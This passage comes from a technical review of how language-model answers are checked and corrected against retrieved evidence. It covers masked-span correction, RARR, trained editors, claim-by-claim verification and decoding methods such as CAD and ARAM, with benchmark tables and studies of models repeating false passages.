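The prompt tells the model to change only the masked words, but the model writes a whole sentence and may change others. The scoring formula therefore rewards both support and similarity:

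F(x′) = λ · support(x′, passages) + (1 − λ) · overlap(x, x′)

Support is a verifier's estimate of the probability that the candidate x′ follows from the passages. Overlap is ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the candidate shares, in order, with the original claim. λ = 0.5 worked best on validation data.

One of the reported failures shows how the two parts can conflict. The claim was "The Giver is a TV show", and the right correction was "The Giver is a film":

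| Candidate | Support | Overlap | Score at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Giver is a TV show" | 0.975 | 1.000 | 0.988 |
| "The Giver is a film" | 0.997 | 0.767 | 0.882 |

The original scores higher than the correction because it overlaps perfectly with itself. The correction would score higher only if λ were above about 0.91. The more serious fault is in the verifier, which gave a false claim a 97.5% chance of being supported.

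### Voting across retrievers

Mask-to-Correct+ runs the process separately with four retrieval systems and takes a majority vote among the four corrected claims. The choice of retriever matters for a claim like "One Dance was by a Mexican", which refers to a song by Drake, a Canadian. BM25 returned a passage about the Mexican Hat Dance and Contriever returned one about an American ballet company, while ColBERT and MonoT5 found the song.

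Santra and colleagues measured results with SARI, a score from 0 to 100 that averages how well a system adds, keeps and deletes word sequences compared with a reference correction. These are the scores on FEVER and on SciFact, a set of 100 scientific claims, with Qwen2.5-32B as the language model except in the first row:

| Method | FEVER | SciFact |
|---|---|---|
| Thorne and Vlachos's masker and T5 | 35.0 | 23.4 |
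| Prompt without passages or masks | 43.2 | 35.7 |
| Prompt with passages, no masks | 46.9 | 36.3 |
| Mask-to-Correct with BM25 | 46.0 | 35.7 |
| Mask-to-Correct with MonoT5 | 50.4 | 41.7 |
| Mask-to-Correct+ | 50.7 | 38.5 |

The prompt with passages also used MonoT5, so the fair comparison is with the MonoT5 version of Mask-to-Correct, which scored 3.5 points higher on FEVER and 5.4 points higher on SciFact. Masking may not explain the whole difference, since Mask-to-Correct also generates several candidates and picks the best.

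Voting scored only 0.3 points higher than the best single retriever on FEVER and 3.2 points lower on SciFact, where the weaker retrievers probably outvoted MonoT5. It can also reject a correct answer, as when one candidate had the right number of Mormon church members, 15,882,417, but 64,123 won the vote. Processing all the FEVER claims took 37.5 hours with voting and 10.2 without. Santra and colleagues also picked their four retrievers by comparing nine combinations on the same FEVER claims, with scores from 49.8 to 50.7, so the small gain may not hold elsewhere. The better argument for voting is that it protects against choosing a poor retriever, since BM25 alone scored 4.7 points lower than voting did.

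Mask-to-Correct+ had a SARI score of 64.0 on false claims but 34.1 on true ones, which needed no change. SARI exaggerates this gap because it penalizes harmless rewording. When the system changed "An American directed One True Thing" to "Carl Franklin directed One True Thing", it lost points even though the new statement was correct and more specific. Santra and colleagues do not report how many true claims became false.

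### RARR

A masked claim is a single sentence, but most answers are longer. RARR was designed to edit whole passages from any language model, and later editing systems adopted much of its procedure. Gao and colleagues built its main steps by prompting PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, with a few worked examples of each step, and RARR uses no masks or training of its own.

RARR first uses PaLM to generate questions that cover everything in the text that might need checking. It does this three times and combines the questions. For each question, it takes five web pages from Google Search, cuts them into windows of four sentences, and keeps the most relevant window as evidence.

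RARR then goes through the questions one at a time. For the agreement check, it prompts PaLM to state the answer implied by the text and the answer implied by the evidence, then judge whether they agree. If they do, RARR leaves the text unchanged. If they disagree, PaLM identifies the span that needs changing and writes a new version of the text. RARR rejects an edit that changes more than 50 characters or more than half the length of the original. After the last question, it selects up to five pieces of evidence to accompany the revised text.

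One of RARR's examples is a two-sentence answer about India's 7th central pay commission. The first sentence correctly names the judge who headed it, and the second says it was created in 2014 and reported in 2016. RARR searches for when the commission reported and finds a page with the date November 19, 2015, so it changes only the report year, from 2016 to 2015.

Attribution rises from 50% to 100%, because the evidence now supports both sentences. The edit keeps the original intent, so preservation depends only on the edit distance. One of the answer's 131 characters has changed, which gives 1 − 1/131 = 0.992. Gao and colleagues combine the two measures in a harmonic mean:

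F1 = 2 · attribution · preservation ÷ (attribution + preservation)

F1 for this edit is 0.996. Because F1 is a harmonic mean, it is low whenever either measure is low. EFEC, the fully supervised editor from Thorne and Vlachos, shortened the same answer to "The 7th central pay commission in India was created in 2014." The evidence supports this whole sentence, but raters judged that it had lost the original intent, so preservation and F1 are both zero.

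Gao and colleagues compared RARR with EFEC and with LaMDA, a Google dialogue model that searches for evidence and revises its own drafts. Attribution and preservation are in percent, and F1 is on the same scale:

| Text | Editor | Attribution before and after | Preservation | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to factual questions | EFEC | 35.4 → 48.3 | 10.4 | 17.1 |
| | LaMDA | 18.3 → 30.4 | 21.1 | 24.9 |
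| | RARR | 35.4 → 43.4 | 83.1 | 57.0 |
| Chains of reasoning | EFEC | 24.5 → 51.7 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| | LaMDA | 15.8 → 27.0 | 33.7 | 30.0 |
| | RARR | 24.5 → 31.5 | 84.6 | 45.9 |
| Dialogue | EFEC | 13.2 → 48.7 | 23.7 | 31.9 |
| | LaMDA | 16.0 → 27.1 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | RARR | 13.2 → 28.3 | 78.1 | 41.5 |

EFEC always reached the highest attribution, largely by cutting text. It had been trained on single sentences, so it tended to compress a paragraph into one sentence, which is easier to support than several. LaMDA often changed the style because its developers had not optimized it to preserve a draft. These results therefore reflect what each editor was built for more than which one is best.

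Even after RARR's edits, the evidence fully supported fewer than half of the sentences. When Gao and colleagues corrected 30 answers by hand until every sentence had support, they preserved 88% of the text, for an F1 of 93.6. Attribution could therefore be improved without rewriting the text as heavily as EFEC had.

Without the agreement check, an automatic estimate of attribution on factual questions fell from 54.9 to 50.6, and the share of text preserved fell from 89.6 to 82.6. In one case, the editor changed a statement that ocean currents had brought a starfish to the Great Barrier Reef. The evidence described ships' ballast water as a major route for invasive species in general but did not mention the starfish.

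The generated questions helped RARR avoid evidence that merely repeated the draft's claim. For example, searching with the sentence "Georgia is called the Peach State, but California actually produces the most peaches" returned an article that supported the claim about California, while searching with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina.

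RARR still made two kinds of error that also occur when refilling spans. It followed a misleading passage and changed the original network of a 1980s television series from NBC to MeTV, which only showed reruns. It also failed to update text that depended on a correction. After changing "Homer Simpson has 5 fingers" to 4, it kept the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. RARR uses each edited version as input for the next question, so PaLM's input included the new number, but no question prompted it to revise the conclusion.

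### Trained editors after RARR

Some errors cannot be fixed by substituting a better word. Mishra, Asai and colleagues (2024) divide errors into six types in *Fine-grained Hallucination Detection and Editing for Language Models*. Two types, wrong details such as names or dates and wrong relations between two things, usually need a small edit. The researchers recommend removing the other four: sentences that are false as a whole, invented people or things, opinions stated as facts, and statements that no evidence confirms or contradicts. Wrong details made up 48.3% of the errors that annotators found in answers from ChatGPT and two Llama models.

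Mishra and colleagues' editor, FAVA, marks each error with its type, the words to delete and any replacement. To train it, they had ChatGPT and GPT-4 insert errors into about 35,000 correct passages, most of them based on Wikipedia. A Llama model with 7 billion parameters then learned to find the errors and restore the original text. This training is closer to the final task than Thorne and Vlachos's, because the model's input contains the wrong words instead of a mask.

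They tested FAVA on biographies by three models and measured FactScore:

| Editor | ChatGPT's text | Alpaca 13B's text | Alpaca 7B's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7 | 42.5 | 38.8 |
| ChatGPT, no passages | 58.6 | 42.0 | 37.9 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 62.7 | 43.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama 2 13B, no passages | 52.6 | 22.7 | 18.6 |
| Llama 2 13B with passages | 58.7 | 48.6 | 32.2 |
| FAVA | 70.0 | 51.8 | 43.2 |

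FAVA improved all three sets, while the prompted models often made the text worse, even when given passages. The ChatGPT model dates from March 2023, so this is weak evidence about current models. Deleting a false claim also raises FactScore almost as much as correcting it. If three of ten claims are false, the score is 70%. Correcting one raises it to 80%, and deleting one raises it to 7/9, or 78%, but the reader learns less from the shortened text.

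*FRED* (2025) later extended this kind of editor to text with many numbers by training versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 models to edit financial answers. The trained models improved both FAVA's general texts and the financial answers. GPT-4.1 mini clearly improved the general texts but barely changed the financial answers, which *FRED* attributes to limited numerical reasoning. To correct a growth rate, for example, an editor may have to calculate it from figures in a passage that doesn't state the rate.

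*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) keeps RARR's small edits but changes the criteria for making them. Two models from different companies judge each claim against evidence from the original article, Wikipedia and the web. A third model rewrites the claim only if the combined evidence of contradiction passes a threshold. This is meant to prevent one wrong source or verifier from causing an edit to a true claim.

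### Splitting the answer into claims

An editing model given a long answer may miss an error in the middle. Claim-by-claim systems instead split the answer into short statements, retrieve evidence for each, rewrite those that fail the check, and check them again. *RAC* (Li and Flanigan) presents a system of this kind that works with any instruction-following model and is faster than earlier ones.

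Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, applied the procedure to cancer treatment. Their system used GPT-4o and a collection of guidelines on prostate and breast cancer:

1. **Answer.** GPT-4o writes an answer from the seven passages most relevant to the question.
2. **Split.** It divides the answer into claims, typically about seven. One might be "Trastuzumab is indicated for HER2-positive breast cancer".
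3. **Verify.** It retrieves seven new passages for each claim and labels the claim true or false.
4. **Rewrite.** It rewrites the false claims and returns to the verification step, for up to three rounds.
5. **Reassemble.** It rewrites the full answer to include the corrected claims.

Retrieving new passages for each claim worked better than reusing the ones from the first step, which had already failed to prevent the error. The verifier could also rely on details in the question. Otherwise it might have rejected a patient's age or diagnosis because no guideline mentions that patient.

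Medical raters assessed the results on four sets of questions. The neurology questions came from an earlier study, and the tumour-board questions came from real cases that specialists had discussed together:

| | Prostate, 50 questions | Prostate and breast, 60 | Tumour board, 40 | Neurology, 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims that the verifier caught | 78% | 47% | 46% | 52% |
| Flagged claims that were really wrong | 66% | 100% | 85% | 86% |
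| Answers improved | 20% | 10% | 50% | 7.7% |
| Answers made worse | 8% | 0% | 7.5% | 3% |

The system improved more answers than it damaged on every set. The high detection rate in the first column is optimistic because Vladika and colleagues had refined their prompts on those questions, and it is based on only about 34 wrong claims. The largest improvement, on the tumour-board cases, depends on one supervised rater's judgment.

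With four worked examples in the prompts instead of none, the verifier caught 78% of wrong claims, up from 44%, but only 61% of its flags were right, down from 95%. Vladika and colleagues chose four examples because they considered a missed error worse than a false alarm, which the rewriting step could still dismiss. The full process used about ten times as many tokens as the first answer alone.

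They also compared it with Self-Refine, in which a model criticizes its whole answer and writes a new one without checking individual claims. On a benchmark of 20 medical cases, checking claims raised GPT-4o's score by 1.1 points and Self-Refine raised it by 2.9. For the much smaller Llama 3.2 3B, checking claims raised the score by 4.4 points and Self-Refine by 0.8. The benchmark scores answers against a list of criteria, so an answer can lose points for leaving something out. Checking existing claims does little about omissions, which may explain why GPT-4o gained more from Self-Refine.

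### Why a finished loop can still leave errors

The loop ends when the verifier labels every claim true or the system reaches the limit on rounds. Vladika and colleagues found that three rounds were enough to correct all the unsupported claims that entered the loop. But a wrong claim that the verifier accepts at the start never enters the loop. On their second set of questions, the verifier caught 47% of wrong claims, so 53% would remain even if the system corrected every claim the verifier caught.

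More rounds can also lead the verifier to accept more wrong rewrites. Suppose the right answer is not in the collection, so every rewrite is wrong, and the verifier accepts a wrong rewrite half the time. If its decisions are independent, then after three rounds it will have accepted a wrong rewrite for 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of these claims. These claims would be counted as solved even though none had been corrected.

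GPT-4o reassembles the answer after the last check, writing it from left to right, so it can also drop a condition or change a dose that the verifier had approved. Checking the final answer again would catch some of these changes, but the same verifier would miss the same kinds of error as before.

*FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses a different stopping rule, in which the model keeps rewriting the answer until the share of supported claims reaches a target or stops rising. It discards any rewrite that lowers this share, which protects against some bad edits. To judge the claims, it connects each one to every retrieved passage that supports or contradicts it, and computes the probability that the claim is true from the whole network. A claim counts as true above 0.5, false below 0.5, and unverified at exactly 0.5. Each claim starts at 0.5, so it stays unverified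 if no passage bears on it.

In the paper's example, the estimated share of supported claims rose from 0.42 to 0.93, but one claim in the final answer was still wrong. In the main experiments, the same assessment tool guides the corrections and measures the results, so an edit that exploits a weakness in the tool counts as an improvement both during correction and in the reported score. A separate verifier or human raters would be a better test. The checking in Chain-of-Verification is even less independent, since the model that wrote the answer also answers the questions that check it.

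### When the passage does not settle the claim

A search often returns a passage that neither supports nor contradicts the claim. Suppose the system checks Biden's university and finds only an account of his years in the Senate. It has four options:

| Option | Resulting text | Cost to the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | "Joe Biden attended the University of Pennsylvania." | The error stays and may look as if someone had checked it. |
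| Weaken | "Joe Biden attended university." | The statement is true but no longer names the university. |
| Delete | Nothing | The reader does not learn that anything is missing, and later sentences may refer to it. |
| Abstain | "The sources do not say which university Joe Biden attended." | The reader has to find the answer elsewhere. |

RARR tends to keep claims that the retrieved pages don't address. This works well for statements that need no evidence, such as "Video games require electricity", for which Gao and colleagues found that searches mostly returned pages on related subjects. But RARR also keeps made-up claims that no page discusses. Xie and Ni's system likewise leaves a claim unchanged unless the evidence against it is strong enough.

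A corrector can weaken a claim without being designed to. Thorne and Vlachos's corrector changed "Poldark aired on HBO" to "Poldark premiered on TV" because the evidence did not name the channel. Huang describes methods that weaken claims deliberately, scoring the parts of an answer and making it less specific until the expected error is acceptably low. These methods guarantee low error only on average, and they do not ensure that the remaining text is useful.

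FactCorrector and FAVA remove unverified statements. Whether this helps depends on how many of those statements are true. If eight of ten unverified statements are true, deleting all ten removes two errors and eight correct statements. Deletion helps more when the model often invents details, and less when the collection is small and many true statements have no matching passage.

Abstaining works best for a single claim, where the system can mark the claim as unresolved and keep the rest of the answer. Some methods withhold the entire answer, including the parts that were correct. Vladika and colleagues' verifier has no label for an unsettled claim, so the system must either label the claim true and keep it or label it false and rewrite it without adequate evidence.

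A system can also keep the claim and mark it as unsupported. Gao and colleagues recommend showing which parts of a revised text the evidence does not cover, so that readers do not assume the system has verified all of it. This preserves true statements that the search could not confirm, but readers must decide which unsupported claims to believe.

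## How strongly the new text follows the retrieved passage

When a model rewrites a flagged span with a retrieved passage in its input, the new words depend on both the passage and the model's memory. Even if the passage says that Biden graduated from the University of Delaware, the model may write "Pennsylvania" from memory. If the answer already said "Delaware" but the search returned a page about his professorship in Pennsylvania, the model may replace the right name with the wrong one. Making the model follow passages more closely reduces the first kind of error but increases the second.

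### Memory against the passage

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave LLaMA, an early open model, a document stating that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022. When asked how many World Cups Argentina had won, LLaMA still answered two, which was correct until the 2022 final.

Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, report the opposite failure. They asked OpenAI's o4-mini whom Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department. Without a passage, the model correctly named Xavier Becerra. When they supplied a false passage naming Julian Castro and told the model to check the passage but treat it as the main basis for its decision, it answered Castro.

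Early experiments mostly found that models relied on memory. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Longpre and colleagues found in 2021 that models tended to ignore names swapped into documents. Xie and colleagues showed in 2024 that this happened because the swaps were crude, and that models readily followed contrary evidence when it was coherent and convincing. A misleading passage from a real search is usually coherent, because someone wrote it about a real subject.

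### Context-aware decoding

Shi and colleagues' method, context-aware decoding (CAD), makes a model follow its passage more closely without any training. At each position the model computes the probability of every token twice, once with the passage in its input and once without. CAD then scores each token w:

score(w) = (1 + α) · log p_with(w) − α · log p_without(w)

Converting the scores back to probabilities makes each token's probability proportional to p_with^(1+α) ÷ p_without^α. With α = 0 this is ordinary generation. A larger α favours tokens that the passage makes more likely. If the passage changes no probabilities, the formula has no effect.

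Suppose the model is filling in Biden's university, each name is one token, and only three names are possible. The passage correctly says Delaware, and α is 1:

| University | Without the passage | With the passage | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Delaware | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Syracuse | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

The passage raised the probability of "Delaware", the correct name, from 0.2 to 0.4, but "Pennsylvania" was still more likely at 0.5, down from 0.6. Context-aware decoding (CAD) squares each name's probability with the passage and divides the result by its probability without the passage. This gives "Delaware" a score of 0.4² ÷ 0.2 = 0.80 and "Pennsylvania" a score of 0.5² ÷ 0.6 = 0.42, so "Delaware" ranks first.

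Now suppose the model is filling in the year Biden graduated from Delaware, which was 1965, and the passage wrongly says 1966:

| Year | Without the passage | With the passage | After CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 1966 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1968 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Ordinary generation would have kept the right year despite the passage, but CAD changes it to the wrong one. CAD's formula measures how much the passage raises a token's probability, and a false passage can raise it as much as a true one. Huang makes the same point about wrong dates in passages.

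CAD can also promote very unlikely words. A name whose probability is 0.02 with the passage and 0.0002 without it would score 0.02² ÷ 0.0002 = 2, well above Delaware's 0.80. Some contrast methods therefore consider only tokens that are already reasonably probable.

Shi and colleagues tested CAD on Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries with documents that answer them. With the original documents, CAD raised LLaMA-30B's exact-match score from 23.8 to 34.0. On NQ-Swap, a version that replaces the right answer in each document with a random name and counts that name as correct, the score rose from 9.6 to 37.7. This increase means that LLaMA followed false documents more often, so the result on the original documents is better evidence that CAD can make answers more accurate. However, CAD lowered the score of the 11-billion-parameter FLAN-T5, which had already been trained on Natural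 Questions, from 85.5 to 82.5.

### SPREAD

Diffusion language models tend to copy heavily from the retrieved passages. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Potentials of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Diffusion Language Models*, measured the share of words in an answer that also appeared in the retrieved text. On Natural Questions, it was 81.0% for LLaDA and 84.8% for Dream, compared with 77.6% for the left-to-right model Qwen2.5-7B and 70.1% for Llama-3-8B.

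The copied text often didn't answer the question. In the paper's example, a user asks what year the Eiffel Tower was built, and the model describes it as a wrought-iron lattice tower in Paris before giving the dates. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the usual rule of first filling the positions where the model is most confident. The model can be highly confident in a phrase from the passage even if it has little to do with the question, and once the model has kept the phrase, later words build on it.

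The SPREAD method changes the order in which the model fills masked positions. At each step, it compares the model's internal representation of each position with its representation of the question, and fills the positions whose representations are most similar to the question's. It doesn't change the token probabilities and needs no additional training.

Yu and colleagues measured precision, which falls when an answer contains words that are not in the reference. SPREAD raised precision over six datasets by an average of 5.0 points for LLaDA and 12.7 for Dream, compared with the better of two standard filling orders. The paper reports these gains as absolute increases of 15.34% and 30.90%, but those percentages are relative. The share of copied words hardly changed, so SPREAD mainly affected which parts of the passages the model copied.

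They also measured drift as the average difference in meaning between consecutive sentences. On Natural Questions it fell from 12.6 to 4.8 for Dream, but only from 23.0 to 21.8 for LLaDA. This measure doesn't compare the answer with the question, so an answer that stays on the wrong subject would have low drift. Precision also favours short answers, because the references in five of the six datasets average fewer than three words.

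SPREAD keeps an answer on topic but does not check whether it is true. For example, a wrong construction date for the Eiffel Tower is as relevant as the right one. SPREAD would probably help less with span correction than with whole answers, since a five-token gap leaves little room to go off topic.

### ARAM

ARAM, from Kim and Ye, adjusts how strongly a diffusion model follows its passages, separately for each masked position and at each step. Like CAD, it runs the model with and without the retrieved text:

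score(w) = log p_without(w) + λ · [log p_with(w) − log p_without(w)]

With λ = 0 the model relies only on its memory, and with λ = 1 it uses the retrieved passage as in ordinary retrieval. Context-aware decoding (CAD) corresponds to λ = 1 + α, so it always gives the passage more weight than ordinary retrieval does.

ARAM sets λ from two quantities. The signal measures how much the passage changes the model's prediction:

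signal = Σ [p_with(w) − p_without(w)] · log [p_with(w) ÷ p_without(w)]

The noise is the entropy of the prediction with the passage, so it is high when the model remains unsure after reading it. ARAM then computes

λ = λ_max · tanh(β · signal ÷ noise)

with a tiny constant added to the noise to avoid dividing by zero. The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows. Kim and Ye set λ_max to 1 and β to 0.1 in their main tests, so ARAM can weaken the influence of a passage but never raise it above ordinary retrieval.

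The formula comes from an approximation that treats memory as the safe starting point. Near λ = 0, the estimated benefit of following the passage is λ · signal − (λ² ÷ 2) · variance, where the variance describes how unevenly the passage changes the token probabilities. This benefit is largest when λ equals signal ÷ variance. Kim and Ye replaced the variance with entropy because the variance was often higher for passages that contained the answer, which made ARAM reduce the influence of useful passages. Without the approximation, the best value would always be λ = 1, so the preference for memory is a design choice.

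The examples of the university and the graduation year show how ARAM behaves. The first two rows use the same probabilities as before. In the last two, the passage makes the model 98% sure of its answer, and the other two candidates share the remaining 2%:

| Passage | Probability of its answer | Signal | Noise | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delaware (right) | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 1966 (wrong) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
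| Delaware (right) | 0.98 | 4.22 | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 1966 (wrong) | 0.98 | 5.51 | 0.11 | 1.00 |

When the passage leaves the model uncertain, ARAM gives it almost no weight. This keeps the right year, but it also keeps "Pennsylvania", which CAD would have corrected. When the passage makes the model confident, ARAM follows it whether it is right or wrong. Kim and Ye assume that misleading passages usually leave the model uncertain, but a passage that plainly states the wrong year may make it confident.

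They tested ARAM on 1,000 questions from each dataset, with three retrieved documents per question. T-REx asks for a missing fact about a person or thing. The scores are exact match:

| Model and dataset | No passage | Ordinary retrieval | CAD | SPREAD | ARAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, Natural Questions | 9.1 | 17.5 | 1.4 | 19.3 | 30.3 |
| LLaDA, TriviaQA | 27.7 | 44.8 | 7.1 | 51.7 | 67.7 |
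| LLaDA, HotpotQA | 15.7 | 6.5 | 0.3 | 12.6 | 20.7 |
| LLaDA, T-REx | 23.9 | 17.8 | 1.3 | 18.0 | 31.4 |
| Dream, Natural Questions | 14.9 | 35.9 | 23.9 | 35.9 | 37.7 |
| Dream, TriviaQA | 36.7 | 72.7 | 55.5 | 73.7 | 74.4 |
| Dream, HotpotQA | 16.9 | 25.0 | 14.1 | 25.0 | 25.8 |
| Dream, T-REx | 30.4 | 29.7 | 19.3 | 34.5 | 30.0 |

ARAM raised LLaDA's scores by 13 to 23 points over ordinary retrieval, but it raised Dream's by less than two points. CAD, run with λ = 2, lowered every score in the table.

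Kim and Ye also checked which answers to Natural Questions changed when the model had retrieved documents. With ordinary retrieval, LLaDA corrected 13.5% of all answers and changed 5.1% from right to wrong. With ARAM, it corrected 23.4% and changed 2.2% from right to wrong. For Dream, ARAM raised the share corrected from 25.9% to 26.6% and lowered the share changed from right to wrong from 4.9% to 3.8%.

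Better handling of conflicts may not explain all of LLaDA's improvement. Most of the gain came from questions whose answers were in the documents, where the score rose from 24.2 to 41.7. ARAM cannot make the model follow those documents more strongly than ordinary retrieval does, so something else must have helped.

Ordinary retrieval may have made LLaDA's answers too long to match the reference exactly. On HotpotQA, LLaDA did worse with documents than without them. Dream's prompt included examples of short answers, while LLaDA's had only instructions, which may be why Dream had less to gain. A test with λ fixed below 1 would show whether LLaDA needed ARAM's adjustments or just less influence from the documents, but Kim and Ye do not report one.

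ARAM runs the model twice per step, which raised the time per question from 1.55 to 2.07 seconds for LLaDA and from 1.56 to 3.29 seconds for Dream. Kim and Ye tested it only on short answers written from scratch, so its effect on rewriting a span while the words around it stay fixed is unknown.

### Planted false statements

Tests with real search results rarely show how far a model will follow a false statement, because it is often unclear what the model already knew. To control for this, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, first asked each model, without giving it any text, for 111 facts such as national capitals, currencies and the writers of well-known books. They then put a false version of each fact, for example that Sydney is the capital of Australia, among unrelated true statements in texts of 9 or 31 lines.

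They compared two families of models with the same training data and similar sizes. Pythia uses attention, as most current language models do. Mamba is a state-space model, which instead carries earlier text forward in a running summary of fixed size. The table gives the share of questions about 31-line texts on which each model repeated the false statement:

| Parameters, Pythia and Mamba | All facts, Pythia | All facts, Mamba | Facts both knew, Pythia | Facts both knew, Mamba |
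|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M and 370M | 94.6% | 50.8% | 92.0% | 32.2% |
| 1B and 790M | 97.3% | 70.9% | 93.6% | 51.3% |
| 1.4B and 1.4B | 96.4% | 29.4% | 96.7% | 25.9% |
| 2.8B and 2.8B | 95.5% | 76.3% | 94.6% | 75.3% |

Knowing the right answer did little to stop the Pythia models from repeating a false statement in the text. Four other attention models, from the Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 families, repeated the false statement at least 98.8% of the time. Sadi and colleagues excluded a fifth pair of models, with 160 and 130 million parameters, because those models often could not find a planted fact in the text.

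Mamba's lower rates could mean that it read the text less reliably. To check, Sadi and colleagues added true statements about facts the models had not learned. Mamba-790M answered correctly in all 14 cases and Mamba-2.8B in 7 of 8, so both could usually read the text. But these samples are small, and Mamba might still have more trouble reading a statement that contradicts what it learned in training. The model families also differ in ways other than attention, so the experiment does not prove that attention causes the difference.

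The prompt limits what can be concluded about retrieval from these rates. Each text followed two worked examples, which used invented facts and instructed the model to answer only from the text, so a model that repeated the false statement was following the prompt. This probably raised the rates for both families, but it does not explain the difference between them, since the prompt was the same for both. All the models were also small, with at most about three billion parameters, and had not been trained to follow instructions or converse.

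### Do newer models still follow false passages?

Larger instruction-tuned models still often follow false passages, even about facts they know. Lai and Huang asked five of them about events from January 2020 to April 2024, first without a passage and then with a false one. A fact counted as known if the model had answered correctly without a passage. These are the shares of known facts on which each model switched to the false answer under three different instructions:

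| Model | Use both sources and give the answer you believe | Check the passage, then rely mainly on it | The passage may mislead, so prefer your own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 21.9% | 82.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.1% | 70.4% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.2% | 79.6% | 29.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 70.0% | 82.3% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 74.1% | 89.0% | 53.5% |

The model was told both to check the passage and to rely on it. Lai and Huang separated the effects of these two instructions on 902 later events. Telling o4-mini to prefer the passage, without asking it to check, raised its rate of false answers from 82.3% to 97.3%. Adding the instruction to check lowered the rate only to 95.6%.

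The combined instruction also lowered accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, mostly because it declined to answer. The warning that the passage might mislead changed accuracy by less than one point for every model on the older events. On the later events, it lowered o4-mini's accuracy by 2.5 points, because favoring memory over the passage hurts accuracy when the memory is out of date.

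These rates are somewhat uncertain because Gemini 3 Flash both wrote the passages and judged the answers, with no human check. A fact also counted as known after a single correct answer, so some "known" facts may have been lucky guesses.

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They kept only multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time, then put a false document before each question without saying whether to trust it. On four of the five question sets, the models chose the document's answer in most cases. The exception was FaithEval, whose documents contain openly counterfactual claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often.

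Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with the model's prior knowledge. In a second experiment, the models used false documents in practical tasks, such as updating a hospital protocol. They flagged the conflict almost every time for the least plausible false claims, but only about a quarter of the time for the most plausible ones.

The opposite failure, in which the model's memory overrides the supplied text, now seems milder. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested recent models on writing text from true and false data. Kimi K3, the judge that agreed most closely with human raters, scored the texts based on false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale. Another judge found a gap three to four times as large, but still at most 0.2 points.

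A false passage may be especially likely to affect flagged spans, because a detector tends to flag text where the model is uncertain. When instructed to use both sources, Lai and Huang's models gave the false answer on 53.8% to 94.0% of the facts unknown to them, a higher rate than on known facts in every case. But *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* reports that in research on DynamicQA, a dataset of real conflicts between sources, passages were less able to change an answer when the model's own memory was inconsistent. The model's memory could be inconsistent for many of the spans OSCAR flags, where parallel versions of the answer disagree. Neither experiment tested rewriting flagged spans, so it is unclear which effect is stronger there.

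## Why the original error comes back

A system can flag the right words, regenerate them, and get the same error back. Suppose it rewrites the sentence about Biden and the model produces "the University of Pennsylvania" again. The search query may have carried the error and returned the wrong passage, or the model's memory may have overridden a passage that named Delaware. Four other causes can bring the error back during rewriting:

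- The old answer is still in the model's input.
- The rest of the text fits the error and makes it more likely.
- The wrong name is still the model's most confident choice.
- The model does not know the right name, and the passage does not contain it.

The output looks the same whatever the cause, but a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. For example, hiding the old answer cannot help a model that has no better answer.

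### The old answer is still visible

A left-to-right model usually rewrites a claim with the draft in its prompt, so it reads the error shortly before writing the correction. A diffusion model can hide the error behind masks. *Remask, Don't Replace* measures the effect of hiding errors this way in LLaDA2.1-mini, a 16-billion-parameter diffusion model with a built-in rule for editing its own text. Under that rule, the model immediately overwrites a token it has written if another token has a probability above 0.5 in its place. The paper's method, Token-to-Mask, instead turns the doubtful token back into a mask for the model to fill at a later step.

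The table shows accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems, where the model scored 86.6 without any correction. Each row uses one way of finding doubtful tokens:

| A token is doubtful if | Overwrite it | Mask and refill it |
|---|---|---|
| another token has a probability above 0.5 | 89.5 | 89.8 |
| masking parts of the context strongly affects it (infrequent checks) | 87.1 | 88.9 |
| masking parts of the context strongly affects it (frequent checks) | 85.2 | 89.4 |
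| its own probability is below 0.7 | 89.4 | 91.1 |

Masking did better in every row, although the smallest difference was only three of the 1,319 problems. One constructed example shows how the editing rule can fail. In a sentence about medicine, the model gave the wrong verb "eat" a probability of 0.41 and the right verb "take" only 0.25. The rule left "eat" in place because it was still the top choice. Masking removes the word and has the model predict it again, though the model may still write "eat".

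Token-to-Mask hides the old token and also waits for more of the text to appear before refilling the mask. Overwriting the token scored 89.4, and masking it but refilling immediately scored 90.0. Hiding the token therefore added about 0.6 points, and waiting added another 1.1. Neither difference was statistically significant by itself.

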